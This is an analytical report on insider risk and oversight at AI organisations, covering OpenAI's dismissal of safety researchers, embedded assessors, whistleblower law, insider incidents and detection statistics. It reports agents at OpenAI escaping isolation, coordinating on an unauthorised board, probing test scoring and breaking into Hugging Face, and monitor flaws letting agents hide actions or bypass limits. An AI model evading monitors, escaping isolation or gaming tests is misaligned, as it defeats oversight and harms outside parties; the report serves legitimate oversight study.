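Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They argued that developers should preserve this way of seeing how models reach decisions. In summer 2026 staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that would leave less of the reasoning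 written down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal by August. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak also had official reasons to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, investigate. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help, and OpenAI put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

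On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt was the source and wanted to read the three researchers' Signal messages with him. They found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

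In its first public statement, on 1 October, OpenAI accused three unnamed staff of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports. A week later the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied mishandling information, warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

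OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. They attributed the dismissals to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They promised to keep forgiving good-faith mistakes and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly complete. OpenAI gave no further details of the breach.

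Several facts remain in dispute. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI says staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. He wrote on X that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but the Associated Press (2026) reports that he said talking to METR was his job.

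Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, but it had not done so, and in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. If Wang's account is right, an expiry date on her permissions would have prevented the incident.

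The public evidence is not enough to tell whether OpenAI acted fairly. A company that suspects a leak about its model designs cannot publish its proof without revealing more about them, but a company that wanted to get rid of critics could give the same explanation. Someone with no stake in the outcome, such as an outside lawyer reporting to the board's safety committee, could examine the evidence in private and publish a conclusion.

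The case also shows why ordinary signs of guilt are unreliable among safety staff. These researchers were supposed to talk to outsiders, and people who handle secrets have good reasons to delete messages. An investigator therefore needs to compare their conduct with written rules on whom staff may contact, about what and on which channels. Korbak has since asked companies for clear rules on contact with auditors. He also says former colleagues told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but OpenAI's records would not show the conversations and concerns that staff kept back out of fear.

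### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor comes from an outside body and works inside a developer with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for the practice, which nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already use. Earlier evaluators mostly tested models through an external interface, so they learned little about how a company used and supervised those models internally. An assessor on site can read the logs, try to defeat the monitoring and question the engineers who built it.

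In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors would probably not check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure.

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar work and to remain in place continuously. They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because it disliked them, and the assessors would tell readers whether the missing material affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that managers left unresolved would go to the board or a similar body.

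Their three priorities are how AI agents are monitored, what security limits apply to those agents, and whether models behave as intended. None of these covers whether a human researcher had approval for an experiment. Assessors might still come across unsanctioned experiments, since they would read logs of internal work and talk to staff. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site reviewers things they would not say through formal channels, perhaps including concerns they have not raised with managers.

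### The METR and Redwood arrangements

The second trial of monitoring took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research tested whether agents could disable or evade OpenAI's internal monitoring (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). The two testers could read the company's code, internal documents and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it issued them stayed in the building.

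The two outside assessors were valuable to OpenAI because they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security limits and act with all their users' permissions. OpenAI, which received a 61-page report, said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the assessors had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

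The public received much less. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, OpenAI could redact it, and the assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face break-in, had been more open, stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether redactions removed anything important.

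Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, goes further. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

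Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement on the grounds that Anthropic cannot publish some information, including details that could help malicious people or competitors. It says evaluators should be independent and should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and the architecture exclusion is serious. A design that hides a model's reasoning would be an architectural choice, and it was the change that the researchers dismissed from OpenAI had feared. METR could examine how well monitoring worked on such a model, but might not learn why the monitoring had become worse.

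### OpenAI's November programme

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme's protocols for staff discussions, conflicts of interest and publication.

METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire would study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce would examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that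 Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Arrangement | Assessors and length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, from July 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents, monitor settings and about a dozen interviews | Broad summary only, with no independent right to disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Similar to internal risk teams, except for customer data, privileged material and architecture | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
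| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Redactions, and a need for OpenAI to confirm what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

The rules on talking to staff matter most for finding misconduct. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee approaches Apollo's assessors without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a manager's secret experiment therefore could not rely on Apollo to keep the approach private. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more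 people, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Apollo also cannot publish anything based on a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes these terms and welcomes the pilots, but objects that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak concluded that Altman's September promise had been an "overpromise".

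OpenAI's caution has some basis, because embedded assessors are insiders too. If each of six assessors has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all six do is 94%. Their employers can also be attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised visits, company devices and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, an assessor could be less likely than an employee to carry secrets to a rival, because employees can often move to one without waiting.

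A 20-person nonprofit is unlikely to get a team from METR, and most of these arrangements would be excessive for it. It could exchange one reviewer with another nonprofit for a week each year and let the visiting reviewer read every project's logs and talk privately with any member of staff. The visitor would probably find less than a permanent team would, but staff might find it easier to confide in a visitor than in a colleague.

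### Legal protection for people who report

American law only partly protects AI staff who report dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier model developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovered the same danger might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly for reports of broken laws.

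A report to the attorney general may have consequences. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a loss of control in 80 incidents and an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Federal protection for whistleblowers is piecemeal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports about AI dangers and security weaknesses more directly.

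European protection is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, volunteers and former staff as well as employees, and a worker may go straight to a public authority. An employer that dismisses someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had another reason. Organisations with at least 50 workers must set up an internal channel for reports. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

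Neither system would give much protection to the colleague who finds a hidden model at a small nonprofit. SB 53's special protections are aimed at developers. The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so he may have no breach of the law to report. The laws also don't clearly protect a confidential disclosure to an outside assessor, who is not a public authority. A nonprofit that wants staff to speak up therefore has to write the protection into its own contracts, and it could name its assessors as people staff can safely report to.

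### Determined insiders, loyal colleagues and wider circles

Trust gives little protection against someone who has decided to deceive. A spy would post a plausible plan, welcome comments and never use the amnesty. Supporters can reply that determined insiders can also evade surveillance by working on private machines, and that most staff in safety organisations are not spies. This reply is reasonable for ordinary experiments but not for model weights, because one theft could be irreversible. Even an organisation with an excellent culture needs access controls for its few most critical assets.

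Friendship can also stop colleagues from recognising warning signs. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for nine years while paying cash for a house worth more than half a million dollars. Some colleagues noticed his wealth, but he told people it came from his wife's family. A researcher who works late on an unexplained project has a much more ordinary excuse than Ames did, and in a group that prides itself on trust, asking her about it may feel like an accusation.

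Supporters answer that questions should be routine. If every researcher explains at a weekly meeting what has changed since the posted plan, colleagues can ask about the changes without suspecting anyone. An embedded assessor, who has no friendships to protect, can ask the questions that colleagues avoid. The assessor can do this only if free to choose whom to speak to, and OpenAI's November terms restrict that choice.

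Open sharing also means that more people can leak, which is why Conjecture divided up its secrets. If an organisation posted every plan to all staff, they could spot unsanctioned experiments more easily, but hazardous findings would also be more likely to leak. An organisation can avoid much of this conflict by sharing the plan more widely than the result. Colleagues need to know which model the researcher will use and what she will do with it afterwards, but few of them need the data used to train it to deceive.

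## How often staff have acted without authorisation

Measuring p, the yearly chance that a member of staff runs an unsanctioned experiment, would require a full list of cases and a count of the people who could have caused them, and neither is public. AI companies have acknowledged a handful of incidents in which staff acted, or allegedly acted, without permission, usually only after users, rumours or prosecutors had drawn attention to them.

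### Five cases at AI companies

| Case | What happened | Access | How it came to light | Time until discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 (conviction) | Linwei Ding copied confidential files about AI computing to a personal account | Authorised access to the files for his job | Google heard about his startup pitch in Beijing, then searched its logs | 19 months from the first upload | Theft of trade secrets |
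| ByteDance, 2024 (company's account) | An intern interfered with model training | An intern's access to a research project | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disruption to one research project |
| xAI, February 2025 (company's account) | An employee told the chatbot Grok to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump | Ability to edit Grok's instructions | Users got Grok to reveal its instructions | Not disclosed | Slanted answers until xAI reversed the change |
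| xAI, May 2025 (company's account) | Someone made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Ability to edit the instructions without the required review | Users noticed strange replies | Hours | Misleading posts on a public platform |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (allegation) | An engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room | Entry to the building, but no authority to enter the room | Staff found the device behind a television | About two days | None shown publicly |

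The table leaves out the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, because the facts are disputed and nobody has accused them of running an experiment. It also leaves out break-ins by AI agents, which are a separate problem.

Of the five cases, two involve stealing information, one involves sabotage, and two involve changes to a chatbot's instructions. They show that insiders at AI companies do break rules. But none involves an employee secretly training a model or testing a dangerous capability, so they are only indirect evidence about the weekend researcher.

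Ding's case is the best documented. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He copied the contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a month of the first upload, a startup in Beijing had offered him a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China. He did not tell Google about the job offer or the company.

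Google had many of the safeguards that supporters of access controls recommend. It logged file transfers, compared where staff logged in with where they used their badges, and limited these trade secrets to employees whose jobs required them, including Ding. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can steal something, but it doesn't prevent theft by someone who needs the material for work.

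On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, from China to a second account. Google detected this and questioned him within six days. He claimed he only wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Google discovered them around 29 December, after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China. Investigators found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December to make it look as though he was in the office. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* identifies the colleague as an intern.

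A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Accounts differ on how much he took. The indictment lists more than 1,000 files, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

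ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has disclosed much less about its intern. In a statement that Futurism quotes, the company said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. It dismissed him in August 2024 and informed his university. It denied any effect on its products or its large language models, and called some of the online rumours seriously exaggerated. An anonymous commenter claimed that the sabotage had lasted several months and ruined the team's research, but nobody has verified this. Reuters later reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company has not explained how it found the interference, so the case helps little in estimating a detection rate.

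The OpenAI case is still an allegation. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, of planting an audio recorder in a conference room on about 28 September 2026. He had worked at the company since July 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays a Justice Department press release. Staff found the device two days later, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no camera, but The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan nearby nearly a dozen times that month. Prosecutors allege that he returned to the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag elsewhere in the building and found his wallet,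 identification and a similar device.

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, he also searched for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The complaint includes no explanation of what he planned to do with any recordings. OpenAI dismissed him and has found no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. His defence has asked the public to withhold judgement, and no court has ruled on the charge.

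### The changes to Grok

The two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are closer to an unsanctioned experiment. Both involved Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it can alter the model's behaviour for every user at once, so it is reasonable to count it as a modification of the model.

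In February 2025 users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. xAI reversed the change once users complained. If Babuschkin's account is accurate, the employee, like the weekend researcher, meant well and skipped a step that seemed unnecessary. He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture, which makes the case a strong example of the problem behind Raymond Arnold's advice that founders stay small until they know how to preserve their culture.

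On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok then began to raise claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. The next day xAI announced that the change had violated its policies and bypassed its usual review of prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock.

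xAI named nobody in either case, and outsiders had no way to check its account. A company embarrassed by its product has a reason to blame one employee, particularly when the product has been defending the company's owner. Even if the account is true, the speed of discovery depended on Grok having millions of users who could see what it wrote. A model in a private folder has none.

Universities can offer closer comparisons because their researchers need approval for particular studies. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum to test how well language models could persuade people. The users did not know about the experiment. An ethics committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on general values. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers then switched to arguments tailored to each user's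 personal characteristics without consulting the committee again. The moderators learned of the study only because the researchers told them after it ended. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it also said the committee's recommendations were not legally binding, so it is debatable whether the change broke a rule. The case illustrates how a project can move from approved to unapproved work without theft or sabotage.

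### Gladstone's report of unsupervised experiments

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US government agencies, has made the most direct public claim about unsanctioned experiments at AI developers. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies for an investigation they coordinated with the State Department. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the founders learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Jeremie Harris also described staff taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work.

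There is very little public evidence of how often staff have acted without authorisation. If they did so often, it would be a serious problem for every method that depends on an organisation's own logs. Gladstone did not attribute the problems to particular companies, because it wanted to protect its sources. Its account also omits the number of people involved, the dates, the models and any description of the experiments. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether someone used a small open model on a laptop, which might be harmless, or a copy of an unreleased one, which could be extremely dangerous.

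It is also unclear whether anyone broke a rule, because "without proper supervision" is a judgement about what supervision there should have been, and the companies may have had no rule against working on a laptop. Google DeepMind responded that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

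Gladstone's sources may well be right. People inside a company are well placed to see what their colleagues do, and they would have good reason to stay anonymous. But no one can calculate a rate from a claim by unnamed people about unnamed companies. The claim is a reason to ask developers whether their records cover work on laptops, which they could answer without identifying anyone. Edouard Harris thinks security is "far lower" at smaller AI laboratories, but the public account gives no figures for that either.

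### He Jiankui and the people who knew

Biology has a much better documented case of a scientist who went ahead without proper approval. He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to try to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Twins from two of the edited embryos were born in 2018, and a third child was born in 2019. Other scientists condemned the experiment because it exposed the children to unknown genetic risks and because doctors already had safer ways to stop an HIV-positive father from infecting his child.

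Chinese investigators concluded that He Jiankui had deliberately avoided oversight. His team forged an ethics certificate and had other people take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers, who would otherwise have been ineligible for fertility treatment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

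Several scientists outside the team had known of the plan or the pregnancy. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing specialist at Stanford, later recalled telling He in early 2018 that the idea was reckless. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy that April. Mello disapproved and asked not to hear more about it, but remained an adviser for several months. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, urged him to get ethical approval and understood that he had it. Stanford investigated its researchers' contacts with He and found no misconduct.

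These people had ordinary reasons to stay silent. Some had learned about the project in confidence, some thought their objections might be enough to stop it, and some assumed a hospital committee had approved it. An American scientist also had no obvious international body to tell about an experiment in China. Each person knew something that should have worried the others, but none of them was responsible for gathering what they all knew.

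Formal oversight failed for simpler reasons. He Jiankui had been on unpaid leave from his university since February 2018, and the university denied knowing about the work. A forged ethics certificate is hard to detect unless someone checks with the committee. He did not register the trial publicly until November 2018, after the twins were born. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found the registration and published the story that month, shortly before he was due to speak at a conference in Hong Kong and more than a year and a half after the project began.

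Approvers at an AI safety organisation should check a certificate with the people who supposedly issued it, and outsiders who hear about a reckless plan need to know whom to tell. Open discussion is not enough if everyone who objects does so privately to the person with the plan. Several members of He's team helped him, which also makes it harder to assume that a small, committed group will restrain its leader.

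The comparison fails in several ways that affect p and the detection rate. He needed patients, embryos, a clinic and about nine months of pregnancy, whereas the weekend researcher needed a model and two days. He wanted fame and planned to announce his result, so the world was likely to find out. A researcher who trained a deceptive model could delete it after writing down the answer, though somebody else could copy the model in minutes, which is impossible with a child. He also ran his own laboratory and broke national rules, whereas most staff in safety organisations have a manager and break only their employer's rules. His case shows that a determined scientist can get past approval on paper, but we cannot infer from one scandal in a field of many thousands of researchers how often the same thing happens in AI.

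### What a clean record can prove

Most safety organisations have no known case, but this is weak evidence that p is close to zero, because staff who act without authorisation may hide it. Edouard Harris describes a security official who relied on similar evidence about espionage. According to an insider's account reported by The Washington Times, the official was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's work had appeared in China, though a thief would have good reasons not to display a stolen model.

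A clean record does carry some information, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that p is the same for everyone, and that the organisation would notice every unsanctioned experiment. In n person-years of work, the probability of no case is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. High values of p make a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

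e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If the organisation finds only a share d of unsanctioned experiments, it expects to see pdn cases instead of pn, and the bound becomes 3/(nd). The table gives this bound for illustrative numbers of person-years and detection rates.

| Person-years with no known case | Bound if it finds all | Bound if it finds 80% | Bound if it finds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
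| 200 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.15% |

An organisation with 1,000 person-years and no detected incidents can rule out a yearly rate above 0.3% if it detects every incident, but only rates above 1.5% if it detects a fifth of them. The 1.5% limit is higher than the 1% in the earlier model. Both limits are the highest plausible rates, and the true rate could be much lower.

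Growth does not improve this evidence once reviewers are at capacity. In the earlier model, an organisation of 20 people detects 80% of unsanctioned experiments and an organisation of 100 detects 16%. Over ten years with no detected experiments, the smaller one has 200 person-years and the larger one has 1,000, but n multiplied by d is 160 for both, so the upper bound on the rate is 1.9% for both. Either organisation would need about 19 such years to rule out a rate of 1%.

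Finding one case raises the upper bound on p less than managers might expect, from 3/(nd) to about 4.7/(nd). For 1,000 person-years (n) and a 20% detection rate (d), the bound rises from 1.5% to 2.4%. Catching a first unsanctioned experiment does not show that an organisation's staff have become less reliable, since p may have been the same all along.

The calculation also assumes a steady rate, so it would mislead an organisation whose breaches cluster in occasional bad years. The value of d, the share of cases the organisation would have noticed, is usually a guess. If an organisation assumes 80% when the true figure is 20%, its bound will be a quarter of what it should be.

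### Secrecy and the missing denominator

Turning the five company cases into a rate requires knowing how many people had comparable access and how many other cases stayed private. As an illustration, if 10,000 people at AI developers had such access during the roughly three years in which these incidents came to light, and there were no other cases, the yearly rate would be about 0.017% (five cases in 30,000 person-years). If companies detected only a tenth of incidents and the public heard about only a tenth of those, the rate would be about 1.7%. The public evidence is compatible with both sets of assumptions.

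Companies have good reasons to keep incidents quiet. Disclosure can alarm customers, help other insiders and attract lawsuits, and a developer preparing to sell shares has even more to lose. A minor unapproved experiment would probably end in a conversation with a manager, and no outsider would hear about it. Safety nonprofits get less attention from journalists, and they depend on developers and donors who might withdraw support after an embarrassing disclosure.

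There are also incentives to exaggerate misconduct by staff. A company may describe a decision by its managers as the act of one employee, or call ordinary carelessness sabotage. Prosecutors can overstate a case, as the judge's decision on Ding's espionage charges suggests. The public record therefore probably omits many small breaches and may misdescribe some of the large ones.

The public cases are also biased towards conduct that leaves traces outside the organisation. Ding pitched to investors, Grok's posts were public, and the recorder at OpenAI was a physical object that someone could find. An unsanctioned experiment on an internal cluster might leave no such trace. Few of the public cases resemble one, which may be because such experiments are rare or because they are hard to detect.

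### Which position the cases support

The cases moderately support using access controls, provided that a system enforces them. xAI already had a review process when someone changed Grok's prompt in May 2025, but the system let that person bypass it. A technical block on unapproved changes would have helped more than another policy. Google's restrictions did not stop Ding, who had a legitimate reason to see the files. Google later learned from its logs what he had taken, and might have caught him before he resigned if it had checked his transfers earlier.

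These cases give less support for relying on colleagues to speak up. The employee who scanned Ding's badge helped to hide his absence, and several people who disapproved of He's experiment told only him. Neither case shows that colleagues would stay silent in a culture of trust with a safe way to report, which was missing at least in He's case. Outsiders did more to bring these cases to light. Users noticed what Grok was doing, a journalist exposed He, and news of a pitch in Beijing led Google to Ding's earlier uploads. This supports using outside assessors, though they would have to find experiments that leave far fewer traces.

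Supporters of staying small can cite Babuschkin's remark about the new employee at xAI, and the fact that all five company cases happened at large organisations. But large organisations have far more staff who could break a rule, and more reporters watching them, so they would dominate the list even if small groups were just as likely to have incidents.

None of the five company cases comes from a safety nonprofit. But if all such nonprofits together had 1,000 person-years of experience, and the public would have learned of one unsanctioned experiment in five, having no public cases would still be compatible with a yearly rate of up to 1.5% per person. A nonprofit therefore cannot use the lack of public cases to justify a value of p below the 1% in the hiring rule. It would need evidence from its own reviews, and enough of them that finding no unsanctioned experiments would be informative.

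## How well organisations detect and investigate what runs on their systems

To learn how often its staff run unsanctioned experiments, a nonprofit needs someone to notice an odd sign, recognise that it matters, and work out what happened before the evidence disappears. If resolving a case takes four such steps and the organisation gets each right 80% of the time, it will resolve only 41% of its cases. In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, in some cases months earlier. Those incidents are the best public evidence of how well even rich organisations know what runs on their computers.

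### From an unexplained bill to a remedy

Suppose the researcher from the weekend example has submitted her paper, and the deceptive model is still in her folder. Two weeks later the office manager sees a charge for 40 hours of computing that matches no approved project. This signal could also have come from an automatic alert, a colleague's remark or a complaint from a stranger. Someone has to be responsible for following it up, and in an office of 20 that may be nobody's job. The manager might assume the charge is a billing error and pay it.

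Triage means deciding how serious a signal is and what to do immediately. Whoever does it needs a list of approved experiments, enough technical knowledge to read the job's settings, and authority to stop the job without its owner's consent. A small organisation may have only one person who understands its computing system well, and that person may be the researcher who owns the job.

If the charge still looks suspicious, an investigator copies the logs, messages and access permissions to storage that nobody involved can change, and notes when he did so. He also isolates the deceptive model instead of deleting it, because it is evidence as well as a hazard. If the cloud service deletes its logs after 30 days and the bill arrives on day 35, the bill may be the only record left. A small organisation may never have changed the service's default retention period.

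The investigator then has to work out who or what started the job. A log usually identifies an account, which more than one person or program may use. The researcher could have started the job, but so could a colleague who knew her password, an intruder, or an AI agent she had asked to test her method thoroughly. To tell these apart, the organisation needs a separate account for every person and agent, and a record of each agent's instructions. The researcher ran an unsanctioned experiment if she told the agent to use the strong model, but if the agent chose that model itself, no member of staff ran one, though she may have supervised the agent carelessly.

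Finding the extent of the breach is usually the most expensive step, because the investigator is looking for things that nobody has reported, such as other jobs, copies of the model, or effects on people outside the organisation. A nonprofit would probably need the developer's logs as well as its own, and with little time or money it might stop at the first explanation that fits.

The accused researcher should hear the allegation, see the evidence and give her account before anyone decides what she did. She may have an email in which her manager told her to go ahead. The organisation also needs written limits on what an investigator may search, since private phones became part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. In a small office it is hard to find someone who is neither her friend nor her boss to hear her account, so a board member or a counterpart from another nonprofit may have to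 do it.

The nonprofit should delete or register the model, tell the developer that supplied the original, and choose a penalty that reflects the researcher's motive and candour. It should also shorten the three-week approval queue that tempted her to skip approval. If it fears that the developer will withdraw access, however, it may just speak to the researcher privately and tell nobody else.

### Three signals before Hugging Face

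The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented test of these steps. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards switched off. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got past both restrictions. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of the system that runs Hugging Face's service.

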